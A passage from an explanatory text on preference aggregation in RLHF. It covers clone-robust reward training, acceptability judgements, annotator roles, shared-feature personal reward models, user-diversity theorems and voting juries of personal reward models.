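The Borda count depends on the list of options, so paraphrases can affect it. Suppose the developer adds three rewordings of A to the original list, and annotators pick evenly between the four versions. A's average win rate is now 54% and B's is 52%, so A overtakes B although nobody's preferences have changed. The opposite may have happened in the original example, where C comes directly after B in everybody's ranking. C could be a slightly clumsier version of B, and adding it put B ahead.

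Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies even with unlimited data. They propose giving each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The four versions of A would then share roughly the weight that A had alone. If annotators' preferences change only gradually between similar answers, adding a near-copy hardly affects the rewards. But preferences can also change sharply between similar answers. If everyone can tell B from the clumsier C and always picks B, B stays ahead even when B and C share one answer's weight.

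Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, answers about romance had the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added to the data, answers about art did. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The researchers say that this case doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. A developer still has to decide what makes two answers similar, which can be contentious. For example, two answers about abortion may differ by a single word that matters a great deal to readers.

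### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators who choose between two answers must pick a winner, even if they would have been happy with both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore asked people in Malaysia to judge each answer separately. In one example, a user asks when the country became independent. The answer could reasonably be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed.

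The researchers drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models write one answer each to every prompt. Twenty participants judged the answers to 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. They accepted more than one answer in 70% of their 321 responses. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one acceptable answer.

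Participants' high acceptance rate could explain the 79% by itself. They accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were good. Their written reasons are better evidence that they weren't accepting answers indiscriminately. For example, some participants accepted an answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice, although another answer with more practical advice had won.

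Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A reward model gives every answer a score rather than simply deleting the runner-up, and how often the language model then gives each answer depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the language model was equally likely to give A, B or C before training. With a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the original model, the scores in the first table would lead it to give B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it would give B 95% of the time and A about 5%. A small gap in reward between two acceptable answers can therefore lead the model to give one of them only rarely.

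### What pooling does to comparisons with other people

Adding Maria's choices to everybody else's moves the average slightly towards short answers. The model learns that average but not how Maria differs from it. In the earlier population, where half the people usually want short answers and half usually want long ones, the best pooled model predicts each choice 0.53 bits worse than a model that is given each person's rate.

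Comments lose their reference population in the same way. When the lawyer and the nurse both write "too long", the record doesn't show that they had different standards. In a sense, the pooled model has learned what most people like, which is needed to understand "shorter than most people like". But it no longer has the individual preferences to compare with that average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that at least detects some of the disagreement. It learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, without telling the model which comparisons were which. The text of the answers accounted for 77 to 89% of the variation in scores for models trained on only one kind of choice, but 53% for the combined data, a sign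 that the choices also depended on something the model wasn't told.

They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13% of the time when it judged each answer by the low end of its range, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. The range shows that an answer is contentious, but not who objects to it. It also mixes disagreement between people with individuals' own wavering. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't reliably separate the two in anonymous data.

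Interdependent preferences cause a different problem, because the labels can change with the population. For example, 100 annotators might choose between a formal answer and a casual one. Thirty like formal answers, twenty like casual ones, and fifty are conformists who go along with whatever most of the other fifty like. The formal answer gets 80 votes, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher. If ten of the people who like formal answers are replaced by ten who like casual ones, the casual answer gets 80 votes and scores 1.39 higher. Replacing ten people changes 60 labels, 50 of them from conformists whose attitude is the same as before.

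Maria's labels would have stayed the same after such a change, so a developer could reuse them with a new group of annotators. The conformists' labels are valid only for the population in which the developer collected them. If the developer deploys the system to users who mostly like casual answers, the conformists among them will want casual answers too, but the reward model will score formal ones higher.

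The same people might have produced different data. If the conformists follow the majority of all 100 people, including one another, then two outcomes are stable, either 80 votes for the formal answer or 70 for the casual one. In practice, annotators usually work alone and can't see each other's choices, so a conformist has to guess what the others want, and the label depends on that guess.

### Whose preferences annotators report

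Annotators with no wish to conform may also be guessing what others want, because the developer has asked them to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which call for different instructions and ways of treating disagreement.

| Role | What the annotator does | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Applies the developer's own standards to new cases | As error, which a majority vote can reduce |
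| Evidence | Provides evidence about a fact, or about what the community thinks | For facts, a majority vote may be reasonable; for community views, the split is itself the finding |
| Authority | Helps decide how the system should behave, as part of a representative group | As a political question of what is fair |

Suppose everyone knows that 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developer asks annotators which answer they prefer, 60% will say A, but if the developer asks which answer most people prefer, they will all say A. Although people's preferences are the same in both cases, training on responses to the first question leads to a gap of 0.41 between the scores for A and B, while training on responses to the second leads to a gap that keeps growing unless large scores are penalized. Mixing the two kinds of response would also count the majority twice, once through its own members' preferences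 and again through everyone else's reports about it.

Like the Australian students, real annotators know less than this about other people, so their labels about "most people" may reflect stereotypes as well as actual tastes.

Coyne argues that the authority role also requires a random or representative group of annotators, and that the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. A few contractors following a company's guidelines wouldn't qualify. He recommends dividing the task, so that a developer might use experts to check facts and a representative panel to decide what counts as too offensive. If the annotators' choices are all combined in one dataset without explanations, the developer can't separate these roles afterwards.

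### The case for one model

People who defend a single reward model can accept the Borda result and still argue that pooling is reasonable, because much of what people want from an AI system is the same. Almost everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, and on such questions every voting rule gives the same result. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree.

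The evidence is mixed. Changing how often options came up never affected the Borda ranking for 80% of the Pew questions, and pooled training recovered the average reward fairly well in the simulation with three groups. In the Malaysian study, participants accepted the winning answer in 286 of 321 judgements (89%), so one answer per prompt would have satisfied most of them. But the winner was the best of three answers by the same participants' votes, so random acceptance at the same overall rate would have produced 86%. None of these studies measures how much ordinary users agree about the answers they get.

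Sometimes a developer also has to use one policy for everyone. A city's public information service may not know who is asking, and it shouldn't give people different tax rules because they would like different ones. Shirali and colleagues mention both reasons, and think a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. This is a good argument for giving everyone the same facts, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same length or tone, which a user can ask to change without affecting anyone else, though models that adapt to individual users raise problems of their own. A developer who needs one policy also doesn't have to pool anonymous choices, and could instead learn what different groups want and then combine their preferences.

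The remaining argument is that developers should openly choose a method of combining preferences rather than look for a perfect one, because Arrow's theorem implies that every method has drawbacks. The example of the 60% and the 40% shows how much the choice matters.

| Method | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training on every individual choice | B |
| Bradley–Terry training on the majority's choice for each pair | A |
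| Nash learning from human feedback | A |
| Highest average utility | A or B, depending on how strongly each group feels |

B is arguably the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics say it also favours bland ones. A developer who wanted compromise could choose the Borda count, but developers seldom make the choice explicit. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers select annotators and combine their judgements.

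Choosing openly also requires the right data. A developer who has kept every individual choice can switch from the Borda count to majority labels without collecting more feedback. To move towards average utility, the developer needs at least a record of which choices came from the same person, and would have to collect the feedback again if that record was discarded.

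## Learning how each person differs from the population

A developer who knows which choices came from the same person could train a separate reward model for each user, but few users make enough choices for that. Several research groups have therefore proposed models that share most parameters across users and fit only a short list of numbers to each one. On average, knowing who is choosing can improve predictions by at most the mutual information between identity and choice, which was 0.53 bits per choice in the evenly split population.

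### An average plus a deviation

The shared-feature model describes every answer by a few features, such as how short it is and how plain its language is. It gives each user a weight for each feature. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the feature values of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_i$ for user $i$'s weights. To get the user's reward, we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

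If $\bar w$ is the average of all users' weights, we can rewrite this as

$$r_i(x,y) = \bar w \cdot \phi(x,y) + (w_i - \bar w)\cdot \phi(x,y).$$

The first term is the answer's average reward across users, and the second is user $i$'s deviation from that average. Suppose Maria's weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for plain language, and the average weights are 0.5 and 1. If one answer is a unit shorter than another and otherwise the same, Maria's reward for it is 2 points higher. The average user's preference for brevity accounts for 0.5 of those points, and Maria's deviation accounts for the other 1.5. Plain language doesn't contribute to her deviation, because she values it as much as the average user does. When she says "I like shorter answers than most people", she is describing this deviation.

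The average reward here differs from what pooled training learns. In the earlier example of two groups with gaps of 3 and −1, pooling the choices gave a gap of 0.45, although the average gap was 1. A model with personal weights can estimate the two gaps separately and then average them. But the weights, like pooled scores, are still scaled by how consistently people choose.

### Training the model and adding a new user

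Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train such a model as follows:

1. They label each pairwise choice with a code for the person who made it. The code doesn't have to reveal who the person is.
2. They take a language model and replace its final layer with several outputs, one for each feature. Nobody tells the model what the features should be.
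3. They adjust the features and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. When a new user arrives, they freeze the features and fit only that user's weights.

The loss for each choice is the Bradley–Terry loss with the chooser's own weights in it:

$$-\log \sigma\big(w_i \cdot [\phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)]\big).$$

With the features frozen, step 4 is logistic regression, a standard method that is easy to fit because it can't get stuck in a false optimum. For example, if a new user compares ten pairs of answers that are identical except that one is a unit shorter, and picks the shorter one eight times, the best-fitting weight for brevity is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

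If the user picks the short answer all ten times, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the fitted model would predict that the user always picks the short answer. A developer can prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the population's average weights. Someone who has made no choices then gets those average weights, and each choice moves the estimate towards that person's own taste.

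### When the training users are too alike

Suppose only accuracy $a$ and kindness $k$ matter, and every training user values them in the ratio 2 to 1. Some users choose more consistently than others, so user $i$'s reward is $c_i(2a + k)$ with a positive $c_i$. All their choices depend on the combined score $2a + k$. A model with this score as its only feature predicts their choices as well as any model can, and collecting more of their choices would never reveal that the score combines two features.

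Now a newcomer arrives who values accuracy and kindness in the ratio 1 to 2.

| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness | Learned feature, $2a+k$ | Newcomer's reward, $a+2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newcomer ranks the answers Q, P, R. The model ranks them P, Q, R if the weight on its one feature is positive, and it ranks them R, Q, P if the weight is negative. No weight gives the newcomer's ranking, however many choices the newcomer makes.

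In principle, a single training user who weighed accuracy and kindness in a different ratio would solve the problem. If the ratio were only slightly different, the developer would need a great many choices to detect it. The model's ability to represent a newcomer therefore depends on how earlier users differed from one another. The developer could also add a kindness feature by hand. Barreto and colleagues suggest doing this for agreed measures such as safety and factuality, but it only works for features somebody has thought of.

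### The same rewards from different features

Even when users differ enough, their choices don't determine the features. Suppose someone's reward is $2a + k$, where $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is kindness. The features $a + k$ and $a - k$, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, give the same reward, since $1.5(a+k) + 0.5(a-k) = 2a + k$. In general, for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\phi$ with $A\phi$ and every $w_i$ with $(A^{-1})^\top w_i$ leaves all rewards the same.

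How a person appears to differ from others depends on which features the model uses. If the average weights are 2 and 1 and the newcomer's are 1 and 2, the newcomer differs from the average on both accuracy and kindness. With the other pair of features, the average weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and the newcomer's are 1.5 and −0.5, so the newcomer differs on only one feature. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so it is safer to measure how unusual someone is by their predicted choices, as the measure in bits does, than by counting the features on which they differ or comparing weights.

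### Kang's theorem on user diversity

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks how diverse users have to be for a system with shared features to learn what each of them wants. In each round, one of a fixed set of users enters a prompt, and the system offers a few answers, favouring those it scores highly for that user. The user picks one, and the system refits its features and weights. Its regret for the round is how much worse its top-ranked answer is than the user's favourite, measured by the user's reward.

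Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. If they aren't, worst-case total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The second result applies to any learning method that keeps each answer's probability at or above some minimum fraction of its probability under the original model.

A learner might confuse mistaken features with the true ones. Let $g(x,y)$ be the difference between the mistaken and the true feature values. The diversity condition requires the average of $(w_i \cdot g)^2$ over users and answers to stay above some positive number for all mistakes that come with almost correct weights but still lead to bad recommendations. This average measures how much a mistake changes people's rewards, and so how visible it is in their choices. The condition holds if users' weights span every direction,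 because every mistake then changes some user's rewards. Users who all value accuracy and kindness 2 to 1 fail this stricter spanning test, since overstating accuracy by 1 and understating kindness by 2 leaves all their rewards unchanged.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the possible features and weights form a closed, bounded set and vary continuously, and that each user's favourite answer beats every other answer by at least a fixed margin.

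These assumptions seem to guarantee the diversity condition, which would leave the second result with no cases to apply to. A mistake that leaves everyone's rewards unchanged also leaves their favourite answers unchanged, so it causes no regret. Because of the fixed margin, mistakes that change rewards only very slightly cause no regret either. In the extreme case, where all users are identical, learning their preferences amounts to learning a single reward function, and Kang cites his own earlier proof that regret is bounded there. His theorem for data collected in advance also derives fast learning from the two assumptions without requiring diversity.

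So diversity probably isn't necessary for serving a system's existing users. It is necessary for serving newcomers with different tastes, as the 2 to 1 example shows, but Kang's theorem doesn't cover them because its set of users is fixed.

Kang's simulations don't settle the matter. In three runs of 400,000 rounds with ten simulated users, over 99% of the regret arose in the first half. When the data was collected in advance, with 10, 50 and 100 users, regret fell roughly exponentially as the sample grew. But he chose the ten users so that their weights spanned all ten features, and he didn't compare them with a less diverse group.

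### Results for unseen users

Barreto and colleagues study newcomers directly by proving a bound on the difference between a model's training loss and its loss on the whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, collecting more choices from each never brings the bound to zero, but adding raters does. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a different rater. Developers can't follow this literally, because if no two choices share a rater, the rater codes add no information.

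To test the model, the researchers simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and the number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different users. They trained the model on about 61,000 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 users who weren't in the training data. Using ten choices from each new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices, more than a single reward model for everyone. When the researchers used each model's scores to select the best of up to 40 answers, the simulated users preferred the personalized model's selection more often, and its lead grew with the number of answers.

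They also tried refitting the final layer of an ordinary reward model to each new user. This did no better than leaving the model as it was, which suggests that pooled training doesn't produce features that distinguish users. However, a final layer has far more than 32 weights, so ten choices may have been too few to fit it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt, though both are language models from 2024 and newer ones might do better.

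The simulated users suit the method unusually well, because their choices follow a weighted sum of features exactly. The method's advantage over a single reward model shrank when Barreto and colleagues made the users more alike. In a more realistic test, they treated eight or ten existing reward models as the users, trained on all but one of them, and fitted the remaining one from 50 choices. The personal model matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most cases. But they had kept only the pairs of answers on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on an ordinary mix of prompts. Rezk and colleagues, whose 2025 study Kang cites, found that models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones.

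### Comparing users directly

Qiu and colleagues compare users directly, which the shared-feature model does not do. They have a language model list how a reviewer differs from four others in writing style, emotional tone and content. They tested this against methods that use only the reviewer's own history, and against some that add another user's review without an explicit comparison. The table gives some of their results for book reviews. They measured word overlap with METEOR, a standard score, and had a second language model judge how well each generated review matched the user's real one.

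| Information for the model | Word overlap | Judged match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.151 | 0.550 |
| User's past reviews | 0.217 | 0.616 |
| Summary of the user's past reviews | 0.228 | 0.628 |
| User's past reviews and one by a similar user | 0.237 | 0.629 |
| Full method | 0.241 | 0.630 |
| Full method, with randomly chosen reviewers | 0.238 | 0.627 |
| Full method, without the three kinds of difference | 0.234 | 0.615 |

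None of these variants removes only the comparison. The closest is the summary of the user's own reviews. The full method beats it by 0.013 on word overlap and 0.002 on the judged match, but the second difference is well within the variation between runs. When the language model compared users without being told which kinds of difference to look for, the judged match was lower than with no comparison. Some of the gain may come from telling the model to look at style, tone and content, and that instruction could also improve a summary of the user's own reviews.

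Qiu and colleagues also report larger gains for the half of users whose reviews were furthest from the average. But they measured those gains against a model that knew nothing about the user, and any method that uses a person's history should help unusual people more.

*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* allows a better test. The method converts one of the user's reviews into an embedding, subtracts the embeddings of other people's reviews of the same item, and averages the differences. A second network compresses the user's embedding and this average difference, keeping only a few active features. The language model receives the results along with the text of the user's review. Training changes the second network and its connection to the language model, but not the language model itself.

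Averaged over books, films and music, the method scored 4% higher on METEOR than the strongest alternative and 83% higher on BLEU, another measure of word overlap. It used a language model with 7 billion parameters, while some of the alternatives used one with 32 billion. The next table shows METEOR scores with the smaller model.

| Method | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' earlier method | 0.246 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
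| User's review and its embedding | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| User's review and the difference from others | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| All three | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

Without comparing the user with other people, the new method keeps 93% of its improvement over the earlier method for books, 88% for films and 73% for music. The comparison helps more when the model has less information about the user. Without the text of the user's review, adding the comparison raises the score for books from 0.172 to 0.223.

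This is partly because the difference is the user's embedding minus the average of the others. If a model already has the user's embedding, the difference adds only what other people wrote about the same item, and a language model can partly predict that from its earlier training.

### Features that people can read

The features in these models are lists of numbers without names. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for features that people can understand. For each pair of answers, they subtract one embedding from the other and train a network to rebuild the result from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then uses examples to write a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". Across seven datasets, these features predicted annotators' choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and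 1 is perfect. A full reward model scored 0.77. When annotators had explained a choice in their own words, the explanation matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The features have very different effects across datasets. On LMArena, a public site where people vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers it by 14 points. Reddit users like jokes and informal language, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. Developers often mix such datasets, and a single reward model trained on the mix has to average over these conflicts. But the prompts and answers also differ between datasets, so the same person might want a joke on Reddit and a serious answer elsewhere.

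A small average effect can also hide disagreement among annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, saying that the right answer depends on the user's circumstances changes the win rate by only 1 point. Annotators could be indifferent to such statements or evenly split over them, and personal weights can distinguish the two. Movva and colleagues fitted these weights from a few choices by each annotator in this dataset and report that the weights improved predictions of the annotator's other choices. Because the features have descriptions, a developer can also restrict personal weights to some of them. Users could then get the format they prefer, such as paragraphs instead of bullet points, without also getting answers that only repeat their political views.

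A preference can appear in the data only if the answers differ in the relevant way. If every answer took a secular view, nobody's choices could show a preference for a religious one, even if the annotators disagreed strongly about religion. PRISM collected answers from 21 language models, and these answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether they refuse. Community Alignment used one model to write four answers with deliberately different values, so they differ more in content.

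### When other people's preferences change

If a developer recorded only Maria's deviation of 1.5 on brevity, and new users then raised the average from 0.5 to 1.5, the system would wrongly give her a weight of 3. Storing her own weight of 2 would be better. But this doesn't help new users who have made few choices, since the penalty pulls their estimates towards whatever average the developer last computed.

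For some people, though, storing the deviation would be right. Iris runs an online shop and wants product descriptions that are shorter than her competitors' by a certain amount. Her weight is also 2 when the average is 0.5, but it rises to 3 when the average rises to 1.5. To cover both cases, we can write a user's weight as

$$w_i = a_i + c_i \bar w,$$

where $a_i$ is the part that doesn't depend on other people and $c_i$ is how strongly the user follows them. Maria has $a = 2$ and $c = 0$, while Iris has $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$. Choices from a single population reveal only $w_i$, so they can't separate the two women. Choices made under two different averages could, provided nothing else about the person had changed.

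The models described so far treat each user's weights as independent of everyone else's, so they implicitly set $c_i$ to zero. Adding $c_i$ would bring back the circularity problem. If everyone were like Iris, each person would want a weight 1.5 above the average, and they can't all have one.

### A jury of personal reward models

Personal rewards don't settle what to do when one decision affects everyone, such as what a city's public information service should tell people. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes using them as voters:

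1. The developer learns shared features and personal weights from a large set of choices. Freedman allows negative weights, so that one person can dislike what another likes.
2. For each decision, a language model writes several candidate answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, the developer puts a small selection of the original questions to new participants, fits their weights to the existing features, and adds their models to the pool of jurors.

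The jurors contribute rankings, so people who choose more consistently no longer have more influence. The developer can also see the voting rule and change it without retraining. In the earlier example, where 60% ranked the answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, the Borda count picks B. Instant-runoff voting, which Freedman mainly uses, picks A. It repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest first places. Adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result under this rule, which is useful because language models tend to write many similar answers.

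Freedman tests the system on artificial annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with each period equally represented, and finds that both the jury's composition and the voting rule can change the outcome substantially. The equal split is only a test set-up, but anyone choosing a real jury would similarly have to decide whose preferences to include and when to retire old jurors.

Refitting only the weights takes little work, but it limits how far values can change. Freedman's artificial annotators all share the same six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Real participants may come to disagree about something the original participants all agreed on. The existing features might then be unable to represent the disagreement, as with the newcomer who values kindness over accuracy, and asking new people the original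 questions might not reveal it.

A juror's model also may not predict how that person would vote on a public question. Maria's choices show that she likes short answers for herself, but she might want the city's tax guidance to be thorough because other people will rely on it. The developer would have to ask her about that separately.
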